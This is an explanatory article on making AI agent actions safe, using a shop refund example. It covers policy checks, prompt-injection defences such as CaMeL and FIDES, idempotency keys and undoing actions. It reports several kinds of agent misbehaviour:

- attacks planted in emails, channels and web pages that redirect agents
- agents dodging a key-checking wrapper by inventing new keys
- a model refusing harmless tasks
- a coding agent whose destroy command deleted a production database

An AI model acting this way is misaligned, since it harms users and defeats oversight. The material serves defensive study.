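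Tether's developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested it on recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excluded attacks that broke no system-level rule and those that acted through software Tether couldn't trace, such as a database.

Order also matters in customer service. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares several guards on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated requests to an airline, a shop and a phone company. Of the 41 policy-breaking calls that Progent let through, 36 involved the wrong order of steps or the wrong state, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer. Another guard, ToolSafe, let through 28 policy-breaking calls, 24 of which had the same kinds of error.

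A policy engine that stores no history can still enforce such rules if the surrounding code supplies the history. For the refund rule, the history comes from the database's record of earlier refunds.

### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose a customer sends two emails about the same lamp, and two copies of the agent handle them at the same time. Both checks find that the shop hasn't refunded anything yet, so both correctly allow $40, and the customer receives $80.

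Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem on a PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of infrastructure operation. They timed a second program to change the data just before the agent's write. When the check was a separate step, the change fell between the check and the write, and 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe change, the same share as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, a separate check failed in at most 0.2% of attempts, even with 16 programs each making about 20 changes a second. The shop might therefore run for months before noticing the problem.

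One remedy is to give each record a version number that rises with every update, and to refuse the write if the number has changed. This prevented the unsafe writes but also blocked 80% of the actions where the update was harmless. In the shop, the check would block the refund if a colleague had added a delivery note to the order.

A better remedy is to put the condition inside the write:

```
set refunded = refunded + 40
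only if refunded + 40 ≤ paid
```

The database tests the condition and updates the record in one operation, so nothing can happen in between. In the experiment, this blocked no actions where the change was harmless and let through no unsafe writes that the conditions covered. Because the payment provider is a separate system, the shop should reserve the $40 in its own database this way before it sends the payment.

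The remedy works only for conditions that someone wrote down. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expired before the action ran, and all five got through. A condition can also fail when it depends on a different table from the one being changed. They tested a rule against deleting a file that another record refers to. When a new reference arrived during the deletion, the rule failed in all 100 trials. The failures stopped once the program deleting the file and the program adding the reference had to take the same lock first.

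The harness should also track version numbers itself. When the check relied on the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

Some facts can't be checked as part of the write itself. A trading system can't stop the market from moving, so the one in the O'Reilly piece fetches the price again just before placing an order. It cancels the order if the price has moved by more than 2% or the agent's data is over 30 seconds old. The price can still change between this check and the order, but it has less time to do so.

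When the check blocks an action, its explanation affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models in situations where retrying was never safe. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, but in 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and the current value. The check would block these retries anyway, but a clear explanation saves time and lets the agent tell the customer what went wrong.

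### Who writes the rules

People wrote AgentSpec's main rules by hand, including 25 that cover 750 risky coding requests. Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model draft rules from a few examples, and these caught 87% of the risky code. Some drafts were too narrow, such as the one about sensitive files, and others were too broad. Given a vague requirement to avoid unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 banned all pouring, which would also stop a robot from watering plants.

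In Progent, a model drafts a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. Code then checks whether each revision would allow any call the old policy didn't. If it would, the revision needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval. A bad revision can't give the agent more power without approval, but the first policy can still be too permissive, and any policy can be too strict.

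Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the system automatically approved every request for more permissions. The share fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues, however, that such guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are error-prone to write by hand.

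Many companies already have a written policy, but translating it into rules can introduce gaps. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that does the translation and checks the result. By the AgentDojo benchmark's count, only three attacks led to a harmful action, all in travel tasks and across two models. Two created the same unwanted calendar event, one with each model, because the rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. In the third, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. The benchmark's count missed some harm, such as payments that attackers diverted to people the user had paid before.

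Zhang recommends testing each rule on cases it should accept and cases it should reject. For the refund rule, good tests include deliveries 30 and 31 days ago, refunds of $200.00 and $200.01, and an order with an earlier partial refund. The manager who owns the returns policy should approve the expected results, since an engineer may misread the policy and write the same mistake into both the rule and its tests.

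### Tests of two complete systems

He and Yu tested their prototype, which they call a Sovereign Agentic Loop, on 10,000 simulated requests to cloud servers, 2,500 of them unsafe. The policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe requests, such as attempts to delete a live database. A separate consistency check blocked the other 7%, which broke no rule but came with a stated reason that contradicted the facts. In one example, the agent proposed an emergency shutdown because of a critical temperature when the sensors showed a normal one. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, of which the policy engine accounted for 6.8.

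A perfect score is less impressive when the same people build the system and choose the test cases. He and Yu also don't report how often the system wrongly blocked requests, although they mention that all 7,500 harmless requests ran, which implies that it never did. Real requests are likely to include more borderline cases.

The Open Agent Passport gives each agent a signed list of the actions it may take and their limits. Rules for each kind of action come in "policy packs". The published pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason, and it rejects refunds above a fixed limit or with an unlisted currency or reason. It doesn't compare the refund with the order, so with a limit of $200 it would allow a $150 refund on a $40 lamp. The current software also lacks the escalation step, so the shop would have to build its own approval step for large refunds.

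Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the software, tested it in a public contest where participants tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. However, Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as giving the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would have refused legitimate transfers too. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model doesn't change what the check allows, but it can't show how well a usable policy separates legitimate transfers from unauthorised ones. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting the time to reach the server.

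### Legitimate actions that the check blocks

Developers usually test their own guardrails for wrongly blocked actions. With AgentSpec's rules, a household robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks, compared with 58.6% without them. In *Parallax* (2026), fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. When a model-based classifier also screened every action, the system blocked 18 of the 50, mostly because the classifier mistook ordinary file operations, emails and web requests for attacks.

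Shi and colleagues found that their system Progent hardly affected ordinary work. Outside measurements are rarer. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an agent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks with each system. The agent might have failed some of the other 38 without any check, so the result doesn't show how many tasks Progent blocked.

The retail results are the most relevant to the shop. *LEANGUARD*'s own rules, which come with computer-checked proofs, cut the rate of policy violations on τ²-bench from 2.0% to 0.0%. They also lowered the completion rate for retail tasks by 7.9 percentage points, while the rates for airline and phone company tasks rose slightly. At 1,000 requests a day, that drop would mean 79 more failures daily. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that blocks actions it can't find a way to reverse. In retail, it most often blocked returns, exchanges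 and cancellations, which are the tasks a refund agent is meant to handle. Its log doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

A correct refusal can also disrupt legitimate work. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested guardrails learned from past failures of coding agents. Three reviewers judged that 55 of 300 runs lost harmless work, mainly because the agent gave up after a block instead of finishing the rest of the task. If a customer asks to return a lamp and a vase, but only the vase is too old to return, the agent should still refund the lamp.

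Checks can also help agents succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short Python checks on tool arguments and database records raised the share of tasks completed, because they stopped mistakes that the agent couldn't have fixed later.

None of these figures comes from a short, hand-written rule in a real shop. The shop can get its own figures by running the rule on refunds its staff have already approved and reading each case the rule would have refused. This would soon show that the rule blocks refunds for every parcel that never arrived, because those orders have no delivery date.

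## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The refund rule checks a proposal against the order, but it doesn't check where the proposal came from. An agent that reads emails, web pages or customer messages may propose actions that serve whoever wrote them rather than its owner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one string and sends it to the model. Labels in the string show where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to treat an email as information rather than instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of those emails tells the agent to forward the user's mail to a stranger.

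### Why a filter gives no guarantee

Most filters that block suspicious text are themselves trained models, so they offer no more certainty than a second model that reviews each refund. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a furniture shop's chatbot with a classifier that blocks off-topic messages. The classifier labels each message as a whole, so a message that combines a question about sofas with an unrelated demand may get through.

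Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Determined attackers succeed more often than that. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks bypassed a combination of two trained defences every time, and 12 other defences about as easily.

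Newer models resist injected instructions much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and all of them failed. They warn that this may reflect the attacks in their benchmark, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends designing the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail.

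### Patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and all six make the agent less flexible.

The strictest design lets the model only choose from a fixed list of actions. If a customer asks "where's my stuff?", a chatbot might choose "send a link to the latest order". The result goes to the customer and never back to the model, so text hidden in an order record can't influence what the model does next. But the agent also can't act on what it finds, such as by looking up an order and then deciding whether the shop owes a refund, unless a programmer has built the whole procedure as one action.

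A more flexible agent plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call, though it can change what the email says. But the agent can't adapt its plan to what it reads, such as by emailing the deputy instead if the calendar shows that the boss is on leave.

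The plan also has to fix the important arguments. An agent that commits only to "search for files" and "move files" could still follow planted instructions to find confidential documents and move them to a public folder.

The two-model pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text away from the model that has tools, so instructions planted in the text can't reach it. A separate reading model processes the text but has no tools. When the reading model extracts an email address, ordinary code stores the address under a name such as `$VAR`, and the model with tools can write "send the report to `$VAR`" without receiving the address. However, the model with tools can't carry out a to-do list that arrives by email, because it never receives the list. An attacker can still cause the reading model to extract the wrong address.

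Restricting the answers a model can give after reading untrusted text limits the damage that text can do. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. If a separate model reads each file and can only answer yes or no, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect any other file.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines the two-model pattern with a program that fixes the agent's steps in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell Bob about a meeting. The process has five steps:

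1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(to = address, text = "Meeting at 3pm")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, starts to run the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
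3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the address in a set format.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the channel. Every computed value inherits the labels of the values that went into it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. If the policy requires a recipient from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses the call, because anyone in the channel could have planted the address.

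Instructions planted in the channel can't add a step because the program is already written when the interpreter fetches the messages. They can still change the address, which is why the label check is necessary. But the check also blocks the outgoing message when the address is genuine, so here the user has to include Bob's address in the request.

Reader labels protect confidential data. In the earlier example of a calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment to colleagues, a policy on readers would have blocked the email if the appointment's label had named only the user.

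Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL so that software also examines the program before it runs. The software searches every path the program could take and finds the untrusted address in Bob's case without calling any tools. It can also check the order of steps, such as whether the agent resolves or escalates every ticket it opens. It can't check facts that only emerge during the run, such as who has access to a file at that moment, so CaMeL's own checks stay in place.

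### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks hidden in an agent's data, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones. The table shows the results with no defence and with CaMeL in each agent:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
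|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL lowered the model's success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

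The stronger models' scores fell less here, presumably because they write better programs, but the pattern isn't uniform. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21. Most failures on the two benchmarks occurred because the program was already fixed when the agent learned that it needed another step. Some occurred because a tool returned data for a slightly different machine or period than the one requested, and the program used it anyway.

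All the successful attacks in the CaMeL column exploited the handover between agents. The coordinating agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded after that. The change lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0%.

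These runs used no data policies, so they measure the effect of fixing the program in advance but not of checking labels. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on the original AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, and the policies blocked a harmless plan in at least 17 of the others.

Small models struggle to write the programs that CaMeL requires. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. CaMeL cut successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. For one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. Repeated repairs also raised average token use from 28,000 to 94,000 per run. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters, because its programs are usually longer than ordinary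 tool calls.

CaMeL's tracking is also known to miss some of the ways untrusted text can influence a value. Suppose a program sets a refund to $0 and raises it to $40 only if the customer's message mentions damage. If the message doesn't mention damage, the refund stays at $0 because of the message, but the interpreter may still label that value as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version has the same flaw.

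### Labels without a fixed program

CaMeL is one of several systems that use information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s in which software labels data and restricts where it may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that text can be dangerous because of what it influences as well as what it contains.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues present, lets the agent choose its steps one at a time. Each piece of data carries a label for trust and a label for permitted readers. Combining data combines the labels in the cautious direction:

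- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- readable by {A, B, C} + readable by {B, C, D} = readable by {B, C}

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents, but everything it proposes afterwards counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks actions such as payments.

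This flexibility allows some tasks that a program written in advance can't handle. For example, the planning model may have to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no. A policy may accept that answer even when the email is untrusted, because a single bit can't carry instructions, but the answer can still be wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They compared it with an undefended agent and with an agent that had the same policy checks but no hidden variables:

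| Harmless tasks | No defence | Checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against either agent with checks. Hiding the data recovered much of the lost usefulness except in travel, where the policies rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. The security result slightly overstates the protection, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company has to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where an attack will come from.

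Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparisons with an undefended agent are unfair because, in practice, people approve that agent's important actions one by one, while an agent with reliable labels needs fewer approvals. Their successor to FIDES, called Prudentia, gives the planning model the policies so that it can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten tasks, approving the email replaces ten separate approvals.

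With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every important action. With o4-mini, it needed 19 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). However, if the user approves an email without noticing instructions planted in it, the agent will treat those instructions as trusted.

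Xu and colleagues' CapLite is much stricter. The model must list every change it will make before it reads anything, and code accepts a payee, an amount or a destination only if the user's request states it exactly. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of harmless tasks, slightly more than CaMeL but less than half of what the same models completed without a defence. In 43% of its failures on these tasks, the model's list left out a necessary change. CapLite used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens.

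### Where the values in a refund may come from

All these systems trust the user. If the shop's system treated the customer as the user, CapLite's rule would let a customer authorise a $400 refund by asking for it. The trusted request must instead be the shop's standing instruction to handle each message under the returns policy, with the customer's message treated as untrusted data, like a web page.

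The earlier division of work between code and the model then becomes a list of permitted sources:

| Value | Permitted source |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity | The login |
| Item and quantity | The message, but only as a choice from the customer's own order |
| Reason | The message, as a choice from a fixed list |
| Amount | Code, using the price in the order database |
| Payee | The card used for the original payment |

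A message may therefore supply a reason for a refund but never the payee or the amount. If it contains a card number, the reading model can't pass the number on, because its answer has no field for one.

The refund amount depends partly on the customer's message, because code looks up the price of the item the customer named. Strict tracking would therefore treat the amount as untrusted, and the policy would block every refund. The shop can do as FIDES does and accept an untrusted value if it is a choice from a short list. If an order contains a $40 lamp and a $120 set of chairs, a dishonest or manipulated message could then get the chairs refunded instead of the lamp, but it couldn't produce a $400 refund or a payment to somebody else's card.

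The same separation helps with the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the customer's message from the model's input before the model writes its answer. In their example, a car buyer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount. The software turns the buyer's message into a database query and then discards the message, so the model that writes the quote never sees it. In the shop, the model that writes the email could receive only the item, the reason and the decision. The replies would be less personal, since the model wouldn't know that the lamp was a wedding present.

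### How untrusted text can still mislead the agent

None of these designs ensures that the text is true. A customer who falsely reports a broken lamp still gets $40, even though every label is correct. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a planted instruction makes the reading model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. CapLite doesn't restrict the wording of messages, so an attacker could insert a false statement into an email the user requested.

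False information can also determine which of several permitted steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The program has to prepare for events such as a cookie notice, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, and the agent will follow its program and click on it. In the shop, the program sends unclear cases to a member of staff, so a customer can write a deliberately unclear message to reach someone who may be easier to persuade than the code. The approval screen should therefore show the facts from the order separately from the customer's account.

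Somebody also has to write the policies and assign the labels. To reproduce CaMeL's protection for AgentDojo's 74 tools, Nikolaou and colleagues had to consider policies for the 28 that change something and labels for the output of the other 46. Some labels depend on the individual record. For example, a calendar entry's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if a guest did.

Leaving this work to the agent's own model is risky. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Progent, which has a model draft the policy for each task, let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of successful attacks rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more readily and their policies didn't make up for it.

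The refund agent has only three tools, so people can write its policies in an afternoon, but labeling its data correctly still requires knowing where each field comes from. Customers type their own delivery notes, and the order database stores those notes beside the price and the payment record. If the shop marks the whole database as trusted because it owns the database, a customer's text can reach the planning model, which can act on it.

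## Making actions safe to retry and possible to undo

Even when every value in a refund comes from a permitted source, the shop can still pay twice after a timeout, the first failure in its table. The request may never have arrived, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the reply may have been lost. The shop can't tell these cases apart, so sending the refund again risks a double payment, and giving up may leave the customer without a refund.

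An agent can check whether the refund went through before trying again, but the check can miss a request that is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents recover this way, using simulated services that failed in twelve ways. When the service had acted and only its reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests took effect.

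Li proves that waiting longer before checking works only if the shop knows the longest time a request can take. If an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when the original request has vanished, it must resend the request within those ten minutes. When the original is instead 20 minutes late, the agent sees the same things during the first ten minutes, so it also resends, and the customer gets two payments. In tests with delays of up to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour produced the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 minutes on average.

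### A key that makes the second call harmless

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying $40 isn't. Some payment providers prevent duplicate payments by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the shop sends with each request. The provider stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result instead of paying again.

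The shop's code can compute the key like this:

key = hash("refund", order number, request number)

The shop's code assigns the request number when the customer's message arrives. After the timeout, the harness sends the refund again with the same key, and the provider pays once in all three cases. When Li added key support to every tool that needed it, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%.

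A poorly chosen key can block legitimate actions. If it contained only the order number and the amount, a customer with two broken $40 lamps in one order would get only one refund. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found this problem in recorded runs of agents that had resumed work after an error. Keys computed from the content of each call would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases where recovery did harm. But they would also have matched necessary actions in 30 runs, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

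A key can also change when it shouldn't. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key that includes the current block of time, so a retry just after the block ends would count as a new action. Stored keys also expire. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), they last 24 hours by default, so a payment retried after that would be made again.

Two emails about the same lamp get two request numbers and therefore two keys, so the database condition from the policy check still has to catch the duplicate. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that ties each payment to the debt it settles and rejects a second charge for the same debt, even if it has a new key.

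Keys also do nothing if the service ignores them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) dropped replies in 12 simulated workflows run by two small models. Plain retries duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the services recognised them. Those three had no duplicates.

### Why code should supply the key

A model can defeat this protection by writing a new key for the retry. In Li's experiment, agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

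Wording can also affect which key a model picks. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and an invalid one, with clear instructions about how keys work. The model retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly in all 40 cases under both descriptions, so better models may avoid the mistake, but having code choose the key avoids it without the need to test the model.

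Requiring the model to provide a key doesn't solve the problem either. In a small pilot with one open model, Trofimov and Novikov sent every action through a wrapper that required a key. When the wrapper reported a conflict with completed work, the model got around it by choosing a new key. The harness should therefore attach the key itself and overwrite any key the model supplies.

Engineers should also look for retries made by software below the model, since many client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. Li found that without idempotency keys, such retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

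### Resuming after a crash

If the harness crashes and restarts the refund from the beginning, the model rereads the customer's message and may interpret it differently. A message about broken glasses might have produced a refund for two glasses before the crash and four after it. *RippleCP* (2026) describes recovery in such an agent as "a re-derivation rather than a replay". *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once when an agent returns to an earlier saved state, because the model may write a slightly different request that the service accepts as new.

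Durable execution prevents this by saving the result of each step before the next one begins. After a crash, the engine runs the program from the top, but for each finished step it returns the saved result instead of repeating the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends saving the results of model calls this way because the calls can be slow, expensive and impossible to reproduce. The code between steps must be deterministic, so if it reads the current time, it must save that value too.

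Suppose the harness crashes while it is waiting for the payment provider:

| Step | Record at the time of the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the message | "One lamp, broken" | Reuse the saved answer |
| Code checks the order | "Approved, $40" | Reuse the saved decision |
| Code pays the refund | "Started", with the key | Ask the provider about that key, or resend with it |
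| Model writes the email | Nothing | Run normally |

The payment is the difficult step, because the record can't show whether the provider acted. Durable execution guarantees that each step runs at least once, not exactly once, so the payment still needs an idempotency key. The engine also has to record "started" before it sends the request, or a crash could leave the shop with no record of the payment.

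In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these parts separately by crashing a simulated system at chosen moments. With all of them in place, none of 200 crashes and replays repeated an action, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler versions. Switching off the step that checks the target system for what happened still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, the simulated system couldn't determine whether the action had occurred. A shop with this problem wouldn't refund a customer twice, but it wouldn't know whether the refund had gone through. The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which would matter little at 1,000 refunds a day.

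Some services accept no idempotency key and offer no way to look up a request. For these, *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) proposes that the system stop and let a person decide whether to repeat the action. If the person repeats everything that was in progress when the system crashed, the number of duplicated actions is at most the number that were in progress.

### Why retrying a model call is different

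When a database lookup fails because the connection dropped, the harness can send the same query again and should get the same answer. It can also safely repeat a model call that timed out, since the call changes nothing outside the model. But if the model answered incorrectly, a retry samples a new answer, which may differ from the first. Wei (2026) points out in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* that workflow software built for ordinary code doesn't account for this.

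Retrying a model's check until it passes can make a wrong approval more likely. Suppose the model compares a customer's photo with a false complaint and wrongly answers "matches" 10% of the time. If the harness keeps asking until it gets "matches", with up to five attempts, it will accept the false complaint with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the attempts are independent. The shop should therefore retry answers in the wrong format but accept a valid "does not match" the first time.

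Retries also need a limit. Wei reviewed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use a loop in which the model decides what to do after a failure and may retry forever. In Wei's alternative, code allows a fixed number of retries, then a repair to part of the plan, and only then a new plan. Records of failed attempts stay out of the input for ordinary steps so they don't mislead the model. Wei hasn't built or tested this design. A simple version would be enough for refunds. It would retry twice, then hand the case to a person, along with the customer's message, the saved steps and the payment key.

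Offering a model automated checks can make it less likely to ask a person. In Li's tests, the model was told that one software layer would verify an action before repeating it. With that layer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol escalated delayed requests in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the layer, like the model, couldn't detect requests still in transit.

### Undoing a sequence of actions

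Sah and colleagues sort actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. The shop can restore the exact state before a reversible action, for example by changing an order's status back. It can counteract a compensable action with another action, though traces remain. It can't take back an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

A saga, which database researchers proposed in 1987, is a sequence of steps in which each step has a compensating step. If a step fails, code carries out the compensating steps for everything already done, in reverse order. Suppose a person approves the exchange of a $40 lamp for two smaller ones at $25 each:

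| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Reserve two small lamps | Release them |
| Book a courier to collect the old lamp | Cancel the booking |
| Charge the $10 difference | Refund $10 |
| Email the customer | None |

If the charge fails, code cancels the courier and releases the lamps. Cancelling can fail too, so compensating steps need their own keys, retries and limit. They also don't erase what happened. Another customer may have found the small lamps out of stock in the meantime, and a refunded charge still appears on a bank statement.

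The compensating steps should undo only what this saga did. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov studied, the agent emptied a shopping cart that existed before the agent started work. If the saved list of completed steps is correct, code that works from it can't make that mistake.

The email comes last because a second email can correct the first but can't unsend it. If the refund goes through but the email fails, the customer still has the money, and the harness can retry the email. A duplicate confirmation does little harm, so the shop can accept that risk even if its email service doesn't support keys.

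The shop shouldn't rely on the model to be more careful with irreversible actions. After an unclear failure, the agents in Li's study repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Delaying an irreversible action can leave time to cancel it. If the system holds outgoing emails for five minutes, code can still cancel one when a related payment fails. Railway similarly waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, which leaves time to save the data.

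### How DataTalks.Club lost its database and got it back

On 26 February 2026, a cleanup meant to undo one evening's work destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its destroy command deletes everything on that list. Grigorev was adding a new website to the setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The coding agent, Claude Code, had advised keeping the two separate.

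The deletion then happened in stages:

1. Grigorev was working on a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found an empty list and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, and the older state file, which listed the production systems, replaced the current one.
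4. The agent couldn't delete some of the duplicates one by one, so it proposed the destroy command. Grigorev, who hadn't noticed that the state file had changed, let it run.

The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that the agent was running with permission prompts switched off and had instructions to leave production alone. Fortune (2026) also traced the loss to the setup on the new laptop.

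Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's snapshot, but Amazon's cloud service, AWS, had deleted the automated snapshots along with the database. After Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, AWS staff found a copy that wasn't visible in the account. They restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

The cleanup served as a compensating step, but it acted on what the state file listed rather than on a record of what the agent had created that evening. A script with a fixed list of the duplicates' identifiers would not have touched production, even after the files changed places.

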